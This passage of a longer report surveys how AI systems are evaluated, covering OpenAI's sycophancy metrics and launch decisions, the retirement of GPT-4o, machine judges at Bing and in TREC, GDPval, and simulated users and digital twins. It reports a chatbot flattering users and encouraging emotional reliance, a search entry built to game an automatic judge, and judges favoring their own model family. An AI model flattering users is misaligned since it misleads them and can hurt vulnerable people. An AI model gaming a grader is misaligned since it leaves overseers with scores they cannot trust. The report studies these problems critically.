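- to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations

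Three months later, Georgetown Law's brief noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently.

The clearest follow-up was in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, which reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so GPT-5's low offline score partly reflects training toward that kind of score. The real-traffic figures are better evidence because users wrote the prompts themselves, but the grader could still have missed subtler flattery.

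In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for conversations with people who show signs of psychosis or mania. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable answers rose from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance and from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental health. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the old model was bound to score poorly and the results exaggerate the improvement.

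Sycophancy is harder to track after that. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) contains no score for it, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on it. However, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, from October 2026, reports that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong.

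It is less clear that a model's behavior can now block its launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 although both versions did slightly worse on the offline emotional-reliance test than the models they replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes another decline on emotional reliance, which was not statistically significant. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the previous default model. In long conversations with simulated users, 9.9% of its messages on the subject were unacceptable, up from 3.3%. OpenAI released it after online experiments showed no increase in bad responses.

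In May 2025 OpenAI had committed to blocking launches based on such proxy measurements "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". The August decision fits poorly with that commitment, but it did not repeat the April mistake. This time the online experiments measured harmful responses instead of approval, the simulated conversations were deliberately extreme, and OpenAI published the decline. But online tests are bad at detecting rare harms, as OpenAI had pointed out in the GPT-5.1 card. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 goes badly, and each version has 100,000 conversations. If the new version doubles the risk, the expected number of bad conversations rises from 10 to 20, but a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the two versions were equally safe.

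These releases show that a worse score does not automatically block a launch. Behavior may still have blocked other launches, but the cards can't show this because OpenAI publishes them only for models it releases. Outsiders also can't tell whether hands-on testers' opinions now carry more weight, because neither the GPT-5.1 card nor the August 2026 card has a section on them. OpenAI has done better on its promise to communicate more openly, since all these cards disclose declines it could have kept quiet.

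By September 2026, results on the newer tests had improved again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, after requests from paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. Quartz (2026) reported that users started petitions and that some called the model a best friend or a mirror of themselves. Others tried to build their own versions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT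 users are building DIY versions* (2026).

OpenAI could not dismiss this preference for the reason it had given in April, because these users were not just reacting to one pleasing answer. Many had presumably used GPT-4o for months, and they missed it enough to campaign for it. OpenAI had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight than quick reactions, and by that standard their opinion should count for a lot. But they had grown attached to a model whose flattery Altman had criticized, so the product may have helped create the preference. The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases.

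The number of people attached to GPT-4o is also uncertain. OpenAI (2026) justified the retirement partly by noting that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. With hundreds of millions of daily users, that share is hundreds of thousands of people, and the figure leaves out anyone who preferred GPT-4o but did not bother to select it.

Their feedback influenced later products anyway. OpenAI says it "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more warmth and a choice of personalities. GPT-5.1 also did slightly worse on emotional reliance, though nothing published shows that the added warmth was the cause. Commercial pressure also favored a warmer model. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active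 users by 5% by year's end.

Because OpenAI offers several personalities, it doesn't have to choose one group's taste for everyone. In its first statement about the April update, OpenAI had already conceded that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users. The choice helps people prone to delusions less, because they may well pick the most agreeable personality.

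## How machine judges replace human raters

OpenAI overruled its expert testers on the April 2025 update, but those testers had used the model and given an opinion. In much routine evaluation, a machine judge now rates the output and no person looks at it. Web search companies made this change early, and Bing provides the best evidence that it can work.

### Relevance labels at Bing

Search companies have long paid people to judge whether a web page is useful for a given query. Engineers use these judgments, called relevance labels, to compare versions of a search engine and to train its ranker, the part that puts results in order. But like the InstructGPT labelers, these raters stand in for the user. Someone who types the name of a bank usually wants the bank's own site, and a rater who doesn't realize this may rate other pages just as highly. Hiring more raters won't correct the labels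 if most of them make the same mistake.

*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft used language models to label search results at Bing. The team started with labels from people who had made the searches, mainly employees and contractors going about their normal work, plus members of the public who sent feedback. For each query, the data included what the searcher had wanted and which results they marked as good, neutral or bad. This gave about 2.5 million pairs of results, one better than the other, in about ten languages. The team tried different language models and prompts, kept the combination that agreed best with the searchers, and used it to produce labels at scale.

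| Who labels | Accuracy against searchers' own labels | Relative speed | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 1/15 | 5 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 1/100 | 8 |
| GPT-4 with the best prompt | +28% | 10 | 1/20 |

GPT-4's relevance labels were more accurate than those of the best crowd workers and cost a hundredth as much. Microsoft published only relative accuracy, so outsiders can't tell how often GPT-4 was wrong. Bing has used such labels for most of its offline measurements since late 2022, together with expert human raters. When the team retrained parts of the ranker on these labels and changed nothing else, relevance improved by about as much as it normally did in six months.

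The model's agreement with human assessors depended heavily on the prompt. Thomas and colleagues tested 32 versions of the prompt on 3,000 documents from TREC, a long-running series of public search evaluations, where the assessors who labeled the documents had also written the queries. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Asking the model to rate a page's topic and trustworthiness before giving an overall grade raised kappa by 0.21 on average. To the team's surprise, asking it to imagine five raters lowered kappa by 0.13, and telling it that it was a search quality rater lowered kappa by 0.04.

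The team then reworded the best prompt in 42 ways without changing the task, and kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. In older TREC data, two groups of trained assessors had agreed with each other at 0.52, so rewording alone could move the judge from roughly that level to well above it. Nothing in the wording predicted which version would do better, but the team could choose reliably once they had labels. The wording that did best on a random half of the documents beat the original on the other half in 989 of 1,000 trials.

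Bing's machine judge worked because the company had labels from the searchers themselves. These labels were independent of both the hired raters and the model, so the team could use them to find out which was right when the two disagreed. The task also suited a language model because judging public web text needed no private knowledge. People also kept checking the model's labels. Every week trained assessors relabel a sample, and specialists investigate any change in how often the assessors disagree with the model. Large changes are rare, and the specialists side with the model as often as with the assessors.

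Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their tests included a description of what each searcher wanted, which ordinary queries lack, and that the labels would be less accurate without it. They warn that a search engine trained on a model's labels may eventually learn the model's quirks. They had seen no sign of this at Bing, where they could still check the labels against searchers.

### From searchers to hired raters

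Other researchers can copy Bing's prompt but not its 2.5 million pairs. UMBRELA, an open-source version of the judge, reproduces the method without data from searchers. Researchers usually test such judges against labels from hired assessors.

Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, collected 42 sets of machine-made labels, some of them produced with Bing's prompt design, and compared them with TREC assessors' labels. Many of the sets ranked search systems consistently but differed in how generously they scored them. Language models had written ten of the 25 test queries. On those ten, a machine judge could match a hired assessor's reading of the query, but it could not predict what the searcher wanted because there was no searcher.

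Scoring a machine judge by its agreement with hired raters also rewards it for repeating their mistakes and penalizes it for correcting them. At Bing, this measure would have hidden GPT-4's advantage over the crowd workers.

A language model can label a document correctly but rely on the wrong part of it. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, used a collection of Wikipedia articles in which human assessors had highlighted every useful passage. Language models given the same task often picked different text, especially when the useful passage was a small part of a long article. Some models marked too many articles as relevant, while larger and newer ones marked too few. Saha and colleagues conclude that language models can greatly reduce the human work of building such collections but can't replace the assessors.

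### When the judge grades its own work

Evaluation becomes circular when the system under test uses the same judge that will grade it. The mistake would be obvious if a team tested a keyword search engine by counting the engine's own top ten results as correct, but a team can do much the same thing with a machine judge without noticing.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the effect with 60 systems from a 2024 TREC exercise. On the original systems, the machine judge UMBRELA and the human assessors disagreed about which of two systems was better in only about 8% of pairs. The researchers then re-sorted every system's results by UMBRELA's grades and evaluated them again using NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most relevant documents are nearer the top.

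The re-sorting improved the results according to the human labels, so UMBRELA was useful as part of a search system. But it had become a poor judge of those systems. Twelve of them now scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA, which suggests almost perfect search, but between 0.68 and 0.72 under the human labels. UMBRELA and the assessors now disagreed on 18% of pairs overall. The reported correlation implies disagreement on about 28% of pairs among the top 20 systems, which are the ones researchers most want to tell apart.

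This is an extreme case, because the researchers sorted the results with the same grades they used to evaluate them. Nobody had trained the systems on UMBRELA, either. In practice, a team would more likely use a similar judge or train on its labels, and the inflation could be smaller. But such inflation has already happened outside a simulation. One team built an entry for the same TREC exercise to show that the automatic evaluation could be gamed, and the entry ranked fifth under the machine judge and 28th under human assessors.

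A judge may also favor systems that resemble it even when nobody has tried to please it. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) of Google DeepMind had Gemini models grade search results from rankers built on language models, along with results the researchers made by sorting documents according to human labels, in some cases with deliberate errors. On one collection, the ranking sorted perfectly by human labels scored 0.89 with human judges, and the best AI ranker scored 0.75. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the order reversed, to 0.86 for the human-label ranking and 0.95 for the AI ranker.

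This is weaker evidence of bias toward AI rankers than Balog and colleagues suggest, because a ranking built from human labels is bound to win under human labels, just as results sorted by UMBRELA are bound to do well under UMBRELA. The reversal shows that Gemini and the assessors disagreed, but not which of them was closer to what searchers wanted. Stronger evidence comes from two ordinary rankers that used the same method, one with Gemini and one with another Google model. The Gemini judge rated the Gemini ranker significantly better on both collections, while human labels showed no significant difference on either.

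The bias did not extend to text rewritten by AI. When Balog and colleagues had Gemini rewrite the documents in 4,000 query-document pairs, the judge did not grade the new versions higher. They think the aim should be to make better use of human assessors' limited time, not to replace them.

Using different models for writing and grading removes the most direct kind of circularity. Dietz and colleagues describe how Valence, which provides AI coaching for employees, adopted this separation after finding that its machine judge rated the coaching more highly than people did. Valence also calibrates the judge with human labels. It has a good reason to want a machine judge, because employees discuss problems at work with the coach and Valence does not want reviewers reading those conversations.

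### GDPval without the experts

GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI introduced in 2025, used an unusually demanding human standard. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations and are based on real work by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). For a public set of 220 tasks, experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work by AI and by a professional. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as or better than the professional's on 47.6% of tasks.

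Each comparison took an expert more than an hour on average. OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 for each model, which amounts to about a year of full-time work. It therefore also trained a grader based on GPT-5. The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

The five-point gap between the grader and the experts is larger than it first looks. If ties were rare, two graders tossing coins would agree about 50% of the time, so the experts were only 21 points above chance and the grader 16. The grader also agreed less well with experts on work by strong OpenAI models, and OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't assess them reliably. Patwardhan and colleagues recommended human experts and did not consider the grader "a full substitute".

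A more recent version, GDPval-AA, uses neither the experts nor the comparison with a professional's work. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs it on the same 220 tasks. The first version of GDPval-AA used a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, which dates the second version to June 2026. In the current procedure, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a judge compares two AI systems' work on the same task, without their names, and picks the better one. The judge for each comparison is one of three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5.

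The results become Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess on which only the differences between ratings have meaning. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is third with 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, and each rating's margin of error is larger than ten points. Claude's rating also implies that it would win about 82% of comparisons with the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Artificial Analysis fixes at 1600, but it doesn't measure how often Claude would beat a professional.

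OpenAI's GDPval measured whether experts thought AI's work was as good as a professional's, while GDPval-AA measures which AI system's work other AI systems prefer. Artificial Analysis describes the ratings on its leaderboard as coming from "blind pairwise comparisons", the phrase OpenAI's paper used for comparisons by experts. It names the judges on its methodology page, so it isn't hiding the change, but someone who knows the original benchmark could easily mistake the ratings for expert opinion.

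The change makes sense because testing dozens of models with experts, at a year of work each, would be impractical. Drawing judges from three companies should also reduce favoritism toward any one of them, although the top-ranked model comes from the same family as one of the judges. These judges lack a recent check against experts. OpenAI's 66% was for a different grader, which compared AI's work with a professional's, and experts found weaker models' work easier to tell from a professional's.

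Such a check led to a change in another benchmark on the same site. The legal AI company Harvey asked human experts which of two otherwise thorough answers they preferred, and found that made-up facts were a main reason for rejecting one. Artificial Analysis and Harvey then revised their legal benchmark, which models still grade, so that a task with a serious fabrication scores zero, however well the rest of the work meets the criteria.

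### The people who did the rating

At Bing, searchers and trained assessors still had a role after GPT-4 took over most of the labeling. Typical crowd workers were less useful because GPT-4 was cheaper, faster and more accurate. Raters may also produce the data that a company uses to automate their work.

WIRED reported in September 2025 that more than 200 people who rated Google's AI products had lost their jobs in at least two rounds of layoffs. They worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, or for its subcontractors, evaluating and rewriting answers from products such as the Gemini chatbot. Internal documents that WIRED had seen indicated that GlobalLogic was using raters to train a system that could rate answers automatically, with the aim of having it replace the raters.

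The workers' own allegations were mostly about pay and working conditions rather than automation, and some believed they had lost their jobs for speaking up. Google responded that they were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, not of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The documents are evidence of a plan to automate rating, but they don't establish that automation caused these layoffs or that a machine judge was already good enough to do the work. A company could cut its raters for ordinary financial reasons and find out whether the replacement was any good only later, when the people best able to judge it might have left.

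### Judging research proposals

A machine judge can be much better at some tasks than at others. A searcher usually knows soon after reading a web page whether it helped, but it may take years to find out whether a research proposal was a good one.

In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether language models could choose the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error on that 60% is about ten points either way, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing.

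Newer models did no better. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three of them. Two scored close to chance and the third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored slightly below it. With only 92 pairs, that could be bad luck, but nothing in the rerun suggests that the models' general improvement had made them better judges of research. A better prompt might help, as it did at Bing, but 92 pairs are too few to find one, because most of the differences between prompts would be noise.

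## How simulated users replace real ones

A machine judge can grade a finished answer, but testing a customer-service chatbot takes a whole conversation, and someone has to play the customer. Developers often give that part to another language model, called a user simulator. One reason, according to *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), is that AI products such as shopping assistants can gain new features weekly or even daily, while an ordinary user study takes weeks to plan, recruit for and analyze. A simulator can also bring the same complaint to every version of a product and play a customer in distress without putting anyone at risk.

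### How a simulated conversation works

τ-bench, a widely used test of AI agents for customer service, shows the usual procedure. Its tasks involve an airline or an online shop. The simulator receives written instructions with a goal and some constraints, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. It exchanges messages with the agent, which can look up and change records in a database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that a correct solution would have left.

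Some simulators, which researchers call digital twins, model a particular real person. Sun and colleagues asked 40 American shoppers about their background, shopping habits and personality, and turned each person's answers into a short description. A language model given that description then shopped on Amazon with help from Rufus, the company's AI assistant. At each step it read a simplified version of the web page, revised its plan and chose one of a few actions, such as clicking or typing. At the end it filled in the same survey as the shopper.

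Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, build simulated users from recorded conversations. A language model reads a real session and writes a profile of what the user wanted, how they wrote and what would have satisfied them. The simulator sends the user's original first message to a different agent, then has to improvise because the new agent does different work. Mistakes in the profile carry over to the simulator. For example, if the first agent did badly, the profile may describe a justifiably annoyed user as always critical, and the simulator will then criticize good work too.

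A simulator takes part in the conversation, which affects how hard the agent's task is, and may then rate the agent, as a machine judge would. Being realistic in one role doesn't make it reliable in the other.

### An easier customer

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulator with 451 people, who played the customer in all 165 tasks. They also had 31 simulators do the same tasks with the same agent, which used GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

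The simulated customers were more polite and more cooperative. The table shows the differences for GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give the agent everything it needed at once. A person might ask for help with "a return under Sarah", where a simulator would add the email address, order number and date. When something went wrong, people complained that it was ridiculous, while simulators politely suggested trying something else. The agent therefore had to do much less to work out what a simulator wanted than what a real customer wanted.

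Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined six measures of realism into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic customers, except in OpenAI's GPT series. Four models trained specifically to imitate people did no better. The agent succeeded less often with these four than with people, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues think this was because the four models had trouble following complicated instructions.

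The people in this study were also role-playing. They were crowd workers with an assigned problem and no flight or refund of their own at stake. The study measures how much simulators differ from paid role-players, and real customers may well be less patient than either.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in a different kind of task. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people about planning trips, meals, gifts and learning with 1,856 simulated ones. The simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. People tended to work toward a plan one step at a time.

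### Which customers the simulator resembles

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used the shop tasks from τ-bench and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A product team that saw a nine-point rise would probably credit a better agent, but here the agent was the same. (Sonnet 4.5 may have encountered the benchmark in its training data, which would also make it a less realistic stranger to the task.)

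To compare simulated users with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, from those the agent had never solved in five simulated runs to those it had solved every time. This selection set the average simulated success rate at 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, but the gaps at individual levels were much larger than this 4.8-point difference. With people, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had never solved with a simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on those it had solved in three simulated runs out of five.

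Chance probably explains some of the first gap. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so a search for tasks with no successes will also find some that the agent can sometimes solve. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, though with only three tasks at each level, one oddly worded task could make a large difference.

The agent also served some Americans much worse than others. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The gap between simulated and human success rates, averaged over the difficulty levels, was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants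 under 35, the gap was 18.9 points for both Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English, 17.6 for Nigerians and 15.6 for Kenyans.

The simulated success rates were the same in all of these comparisons because the benchmark has only one generic customer. A team that tested only with this customer would see a single success rate near 50% and no sign that the agent failed some people far more often than others.

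Simulation can also lead a team to work on the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real ones, and judged who had caused each failure. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. Failures with real people more often began with a misunderstanding or with the customer only partly carrying out a request. The company still has to deal with these user errors, because its real customers will make them too.

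Developers can try to fix a simulator by changing its instructions, with mixed results so far. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the gap for some of the worst-fitting groups by telling the simulator to be less polite. Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt based on all the differences they had found and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some features of the simulator's messages became more human, but its realism index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and success rates with the simulator moved further from those with real people.

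### Kinder ratings

In the same study, Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested simulators as judges. After each conversation, the human customer filled in a survey about the agent, and GPT-5.1 answered the same questions about the same conversation. On scales of three to five options, GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than the customers' by 1.11 points for how human the agent seemed and by 0.83 points for willingness to use it again. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than the customers about whether the agent had completed the task.

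A company that uses a simulator both to play the customer and to rate the conversation can therefore overestimate its product in two ways. The simulated customer makes the conversation easier than a real customer would, and it overrates how pleasant the conversation was.

τ-bench's automatic check of the database avoids such leniency, but it disagreed with people in both directions. The customers considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check successful, and 33% of those that passed it unsuccessful or only partly successful. People are not necessarily right in these cases. The check may have rejected an acceptable alternative solution, but a customer can also leave happy without knowing that the agent changed the wrong record. A team needs both kinds of evidence, because each can detect failures that the other misses.

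### Checks that miss a biased simulator

A careful team would test its simulator before relying on it. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues at UCLA and Arena examined whether three existing methods of evaluating simulators can detect faults. They planted ten faults in their own replay simulator, one at a time. For example, they instructed it to approve broken work, gave it the wrong goal, or instructed it to excuse one particular agent's errors. They then ran each method on the normal and faulty versions to see whether the scores dropped.

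SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, and VISTA detected five. None of the three methods detected the favoritism, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranks. The methods' combined scores were higher for simulators that approved broken work.

A simulator's favoritism toward one agent is hard to detect because each conversation can look natural. Many real users forgive mistakes, so a simulated user that forgives one seems normal. The bias appears only when someone compares how the simulator treats different agents. A team choosing between its own agent and a competitor's could choose the wrong one by relying on a simulator that had passed every test of realism.

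Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose a broader set of tests that compare the ranking of agents, the behavior of simulated users as a group and the fidelity of each replay to its original user. The tests detected all ten faults, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers designed them in response to the gaps they had found. The tests were much better at detecting a fault across many conversations than at identifying a single bad conversation. The best measure scored a normal replay above a faulty one (with the wrong goal, missing constraints or a similar fault) about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

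The normal simulator kept conversations going longer than real users did. When the researchers cut these conversations off early, some measures of group behavior moved closer to those of people. This made the simulation look more realistic, even though the simulated users left before they could check the agent's work.

The researchers then used their tests to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions, and none came first on all three kinds of test. A simulator from SimulatorArena was best at ranking agents, while the researchers' own matched users' behavior most closely. A team choosing between agents may therefore need a different simulator from a team predicting how customers will react.

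### Simulated A/B tests

Simulated users could save a company the most if they could predict the result of an A/B test before any real user took part. Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AlignUSER* at Woven by Toyota, a technology subsidiary of the carmaker. They trained a small language model on records of people using websites, teaching it to predict what page would follow each action. For each choice a person had made, the model then generated alternatives and explained why the actual choice suited that person better. The researchers trained it on the choices and these explanations. Because the model wrote the explanations, they may be plausible without being anyone's real reasons.

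The training greatly changed the model's behavior. On one shopping dataset, the best version predicted a person's exact next action 52.9% of the time, compared with 21.5% for GPT-4.1. Its sessions were about as long as people's (5.1 pages compared with 5.3).

Bougie and colleagues used 55 past A/B tests from a large food-recommendation platform to check how well simulated users predict real behavior. They ran the competing recommendation methods on the simulated users, estimated how many pages those users would visit, and compared the estimates with the real results. Their best simulator's estimates correlated with the real results more closely than those of earlier simulators.

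Comparing a simulator's results with past experiments is a much better test than asking GPT-4o whether its behavior looks human, which the researchers also did. But a company choosing between two versions needs to know how often the simulator would have picked the winner, and a correlation across tests doesn't show this. Li and colleagues' evaluation at Meta, described earlier, was more useful here because it counted confirmed and unconfirmed predictions. The number of pages visited is also an ambiguous goal, since someone who can't find anything to eat may visit more pages. Bougie and colleagues say that synthetic users should "complement, rather than replace, real human feedback".

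Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2025), in *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, use the simulator for a narrower task. Given what someone has liked in the past, a language model predicts which of two playlists or two lists of news articles that person would prefer. The researchers also check that its choices are logical. Two identical lists should tie, swapping the order of the lists should not change the winner, and if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. These checks need no new human answers, but a model can pass all of them and still be consistently wrong about people's taste. Bonin and colleagues compared the model's choices with logs of past behavior, not with live experiments, and they recommend it only for deciding which candidates to test live.

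The apparent success of the digital twins that shopped with Rufus depends heavily on how it is measured. Sun and colleagues report that the twins matched people's decisions about whether to buy with an F1 score of 0.9. But every shopper chose a product, so a program that always bought something would have scored a perfect 1. The twins picked the same product as their human counterparts in only 1.3% of cases. Matching the exact product is a demanding standard, since Amazon sells many monitors and hiking jackets, and even the same person might not choose the same one twice.

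In the surveys, the twins' ratings did not differ significantly from the shoppers' on most questions, but their comments did differ. The shoppers described specific annoyances, such as Rufus assuming the wrong gender and showing men's clothes. The twins rarely mentioned frustration and mostly praised how efficient and well organized Rufus was. Companies run usability studies largely to find out what annoys people, and a company relying on the twins here would have learned very little about that.

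### Digital twins that answer surveys

Some companies now want simulated people to answer questions about products, politics or advertising that the real people have never seen. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that Simile, a startup in this field, recently raised $100 million, and that its competitor Aaru raised money at a headline valuation of $1 billion.

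The early evidence was encouraging. Simile grew out of a study that built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the twins matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again. Twins built from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of people's answers to over 500 questions each, did about as well. They were 72% accurate on questions the researchers had held back, which was 88% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered twice.

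Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with the people in that dataset, on topics including privacy and luxury goods, and asked their twins the same questions. They measured accuracy by how far each twin's answer was from that person's, as a share of the scale. They also checked, for each of 164 outcomes, whether people who gave higher answers had twins who gave higher answers.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
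|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Random answers achieve an accuracy of 63%, so a figure around 75% is only about 12 points better than chance. Giving the model 500 answers instead of 14 facts improved accuracy by 0.002, which was not statistically significant. The extra answers did help the model distinguish people from one another, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.20. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best setup reached only 0.23.

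Studies with more favorable results continue to appear. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins from the Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey of German households, because companies are more likely to have old customer data than two-hour interviews. Their best twins reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.59. Giving the model a person's raw answers worked better than a written summary of the person.

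The two correlations are hard to compare. Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects, while Kinzinger and Hartmann tested against answers held back from an existing panel, and a person's past answers should predict another answer in the same panel more easily than a reaction to something unfamiliar. Peng and colleagues also note that the study behind Simile reported much higher correlations partly because it calculated them across questions for each person. If nearly everyone likes holidays and dislikes taxes, a twin that reproduces only these shared preferences will do well by that measure, but a company can't use it to predict which customers will buy.

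### Why an average can be right when individuals are wrong

Many business questions need only an average, so twins could be useful without resembling anyone in particular. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, use a thought experiment to separate accuracy about the average from accuracy about individuals. If synthetic answers match the human average, shuffling them among the twins leaves the average unchanged but removes any information a twin's answer contained about its person.

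Wang, Hunt and colleagues used the Twin-2K-500 twins to reconstruct 12 comparisons from behavioral experiments. One tested framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described differently. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in twins, a fairly good match. But once the researchers removed the effect of the wording, the correlation between people and their twins was 0.003. The twins predicted that people would respond to the wording, but not which people would respond more than others.

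The averages were often wrong too. In an experiment on sunk costs, the twins showed a large effect (0.91) in the opposite direction from people (−0.62). In another experiment, where the twins resembled individuals best (a correlation of 0.26), their average effect was also in the wrong direction. Accuracy in predicting individuals is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in predicting averages, and vice versa. Newer models and fuller descriptions improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of real people a study would need.

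A simulator can predict the overall average fairly well and still be badly wrong about a minority. Suppose 90% of a company's customers belong to a group in which 70% want a new feature, and the other 10% belong to a group in which 20% want it. Overall, 65% of customers want the feature. A simulator that treats everyone like the majority predicts 70%, which is off by five points overall but by 50 points for the minority. Peng and colleagues found that twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and for people with strong political views. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers also varied less than people's did, so a product that a few customers would love and most would ignore could look mildly acceptable to everyone.

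New products are also difficult because usually nobody has written about them yet, so a language model can't rely on memory. Language models are trained on accounts of many famous experiments and may repeat the published results without predicting anything. In one of Peng and colleagues' studies, a preselected option strongly influenced the twins' choices in a classic version of the experiment, as it is known to influence people's, but not in a newly designed version. A company should be especially careful with questions about technology itself, because the twins' answers were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than people's were and described targeted advertising as less intrusive.

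An average can also be easy to predict because it varies little. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) draws on 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated how likely they were to buy a new personal-care product. A language model answers in words, and each answer is converted to a rating from 1 to 5 by comparing its meaning with that of reference answers. The survey data are unusually realistic because a leading company in the industry commissioned the surveys to judge real product ideas.

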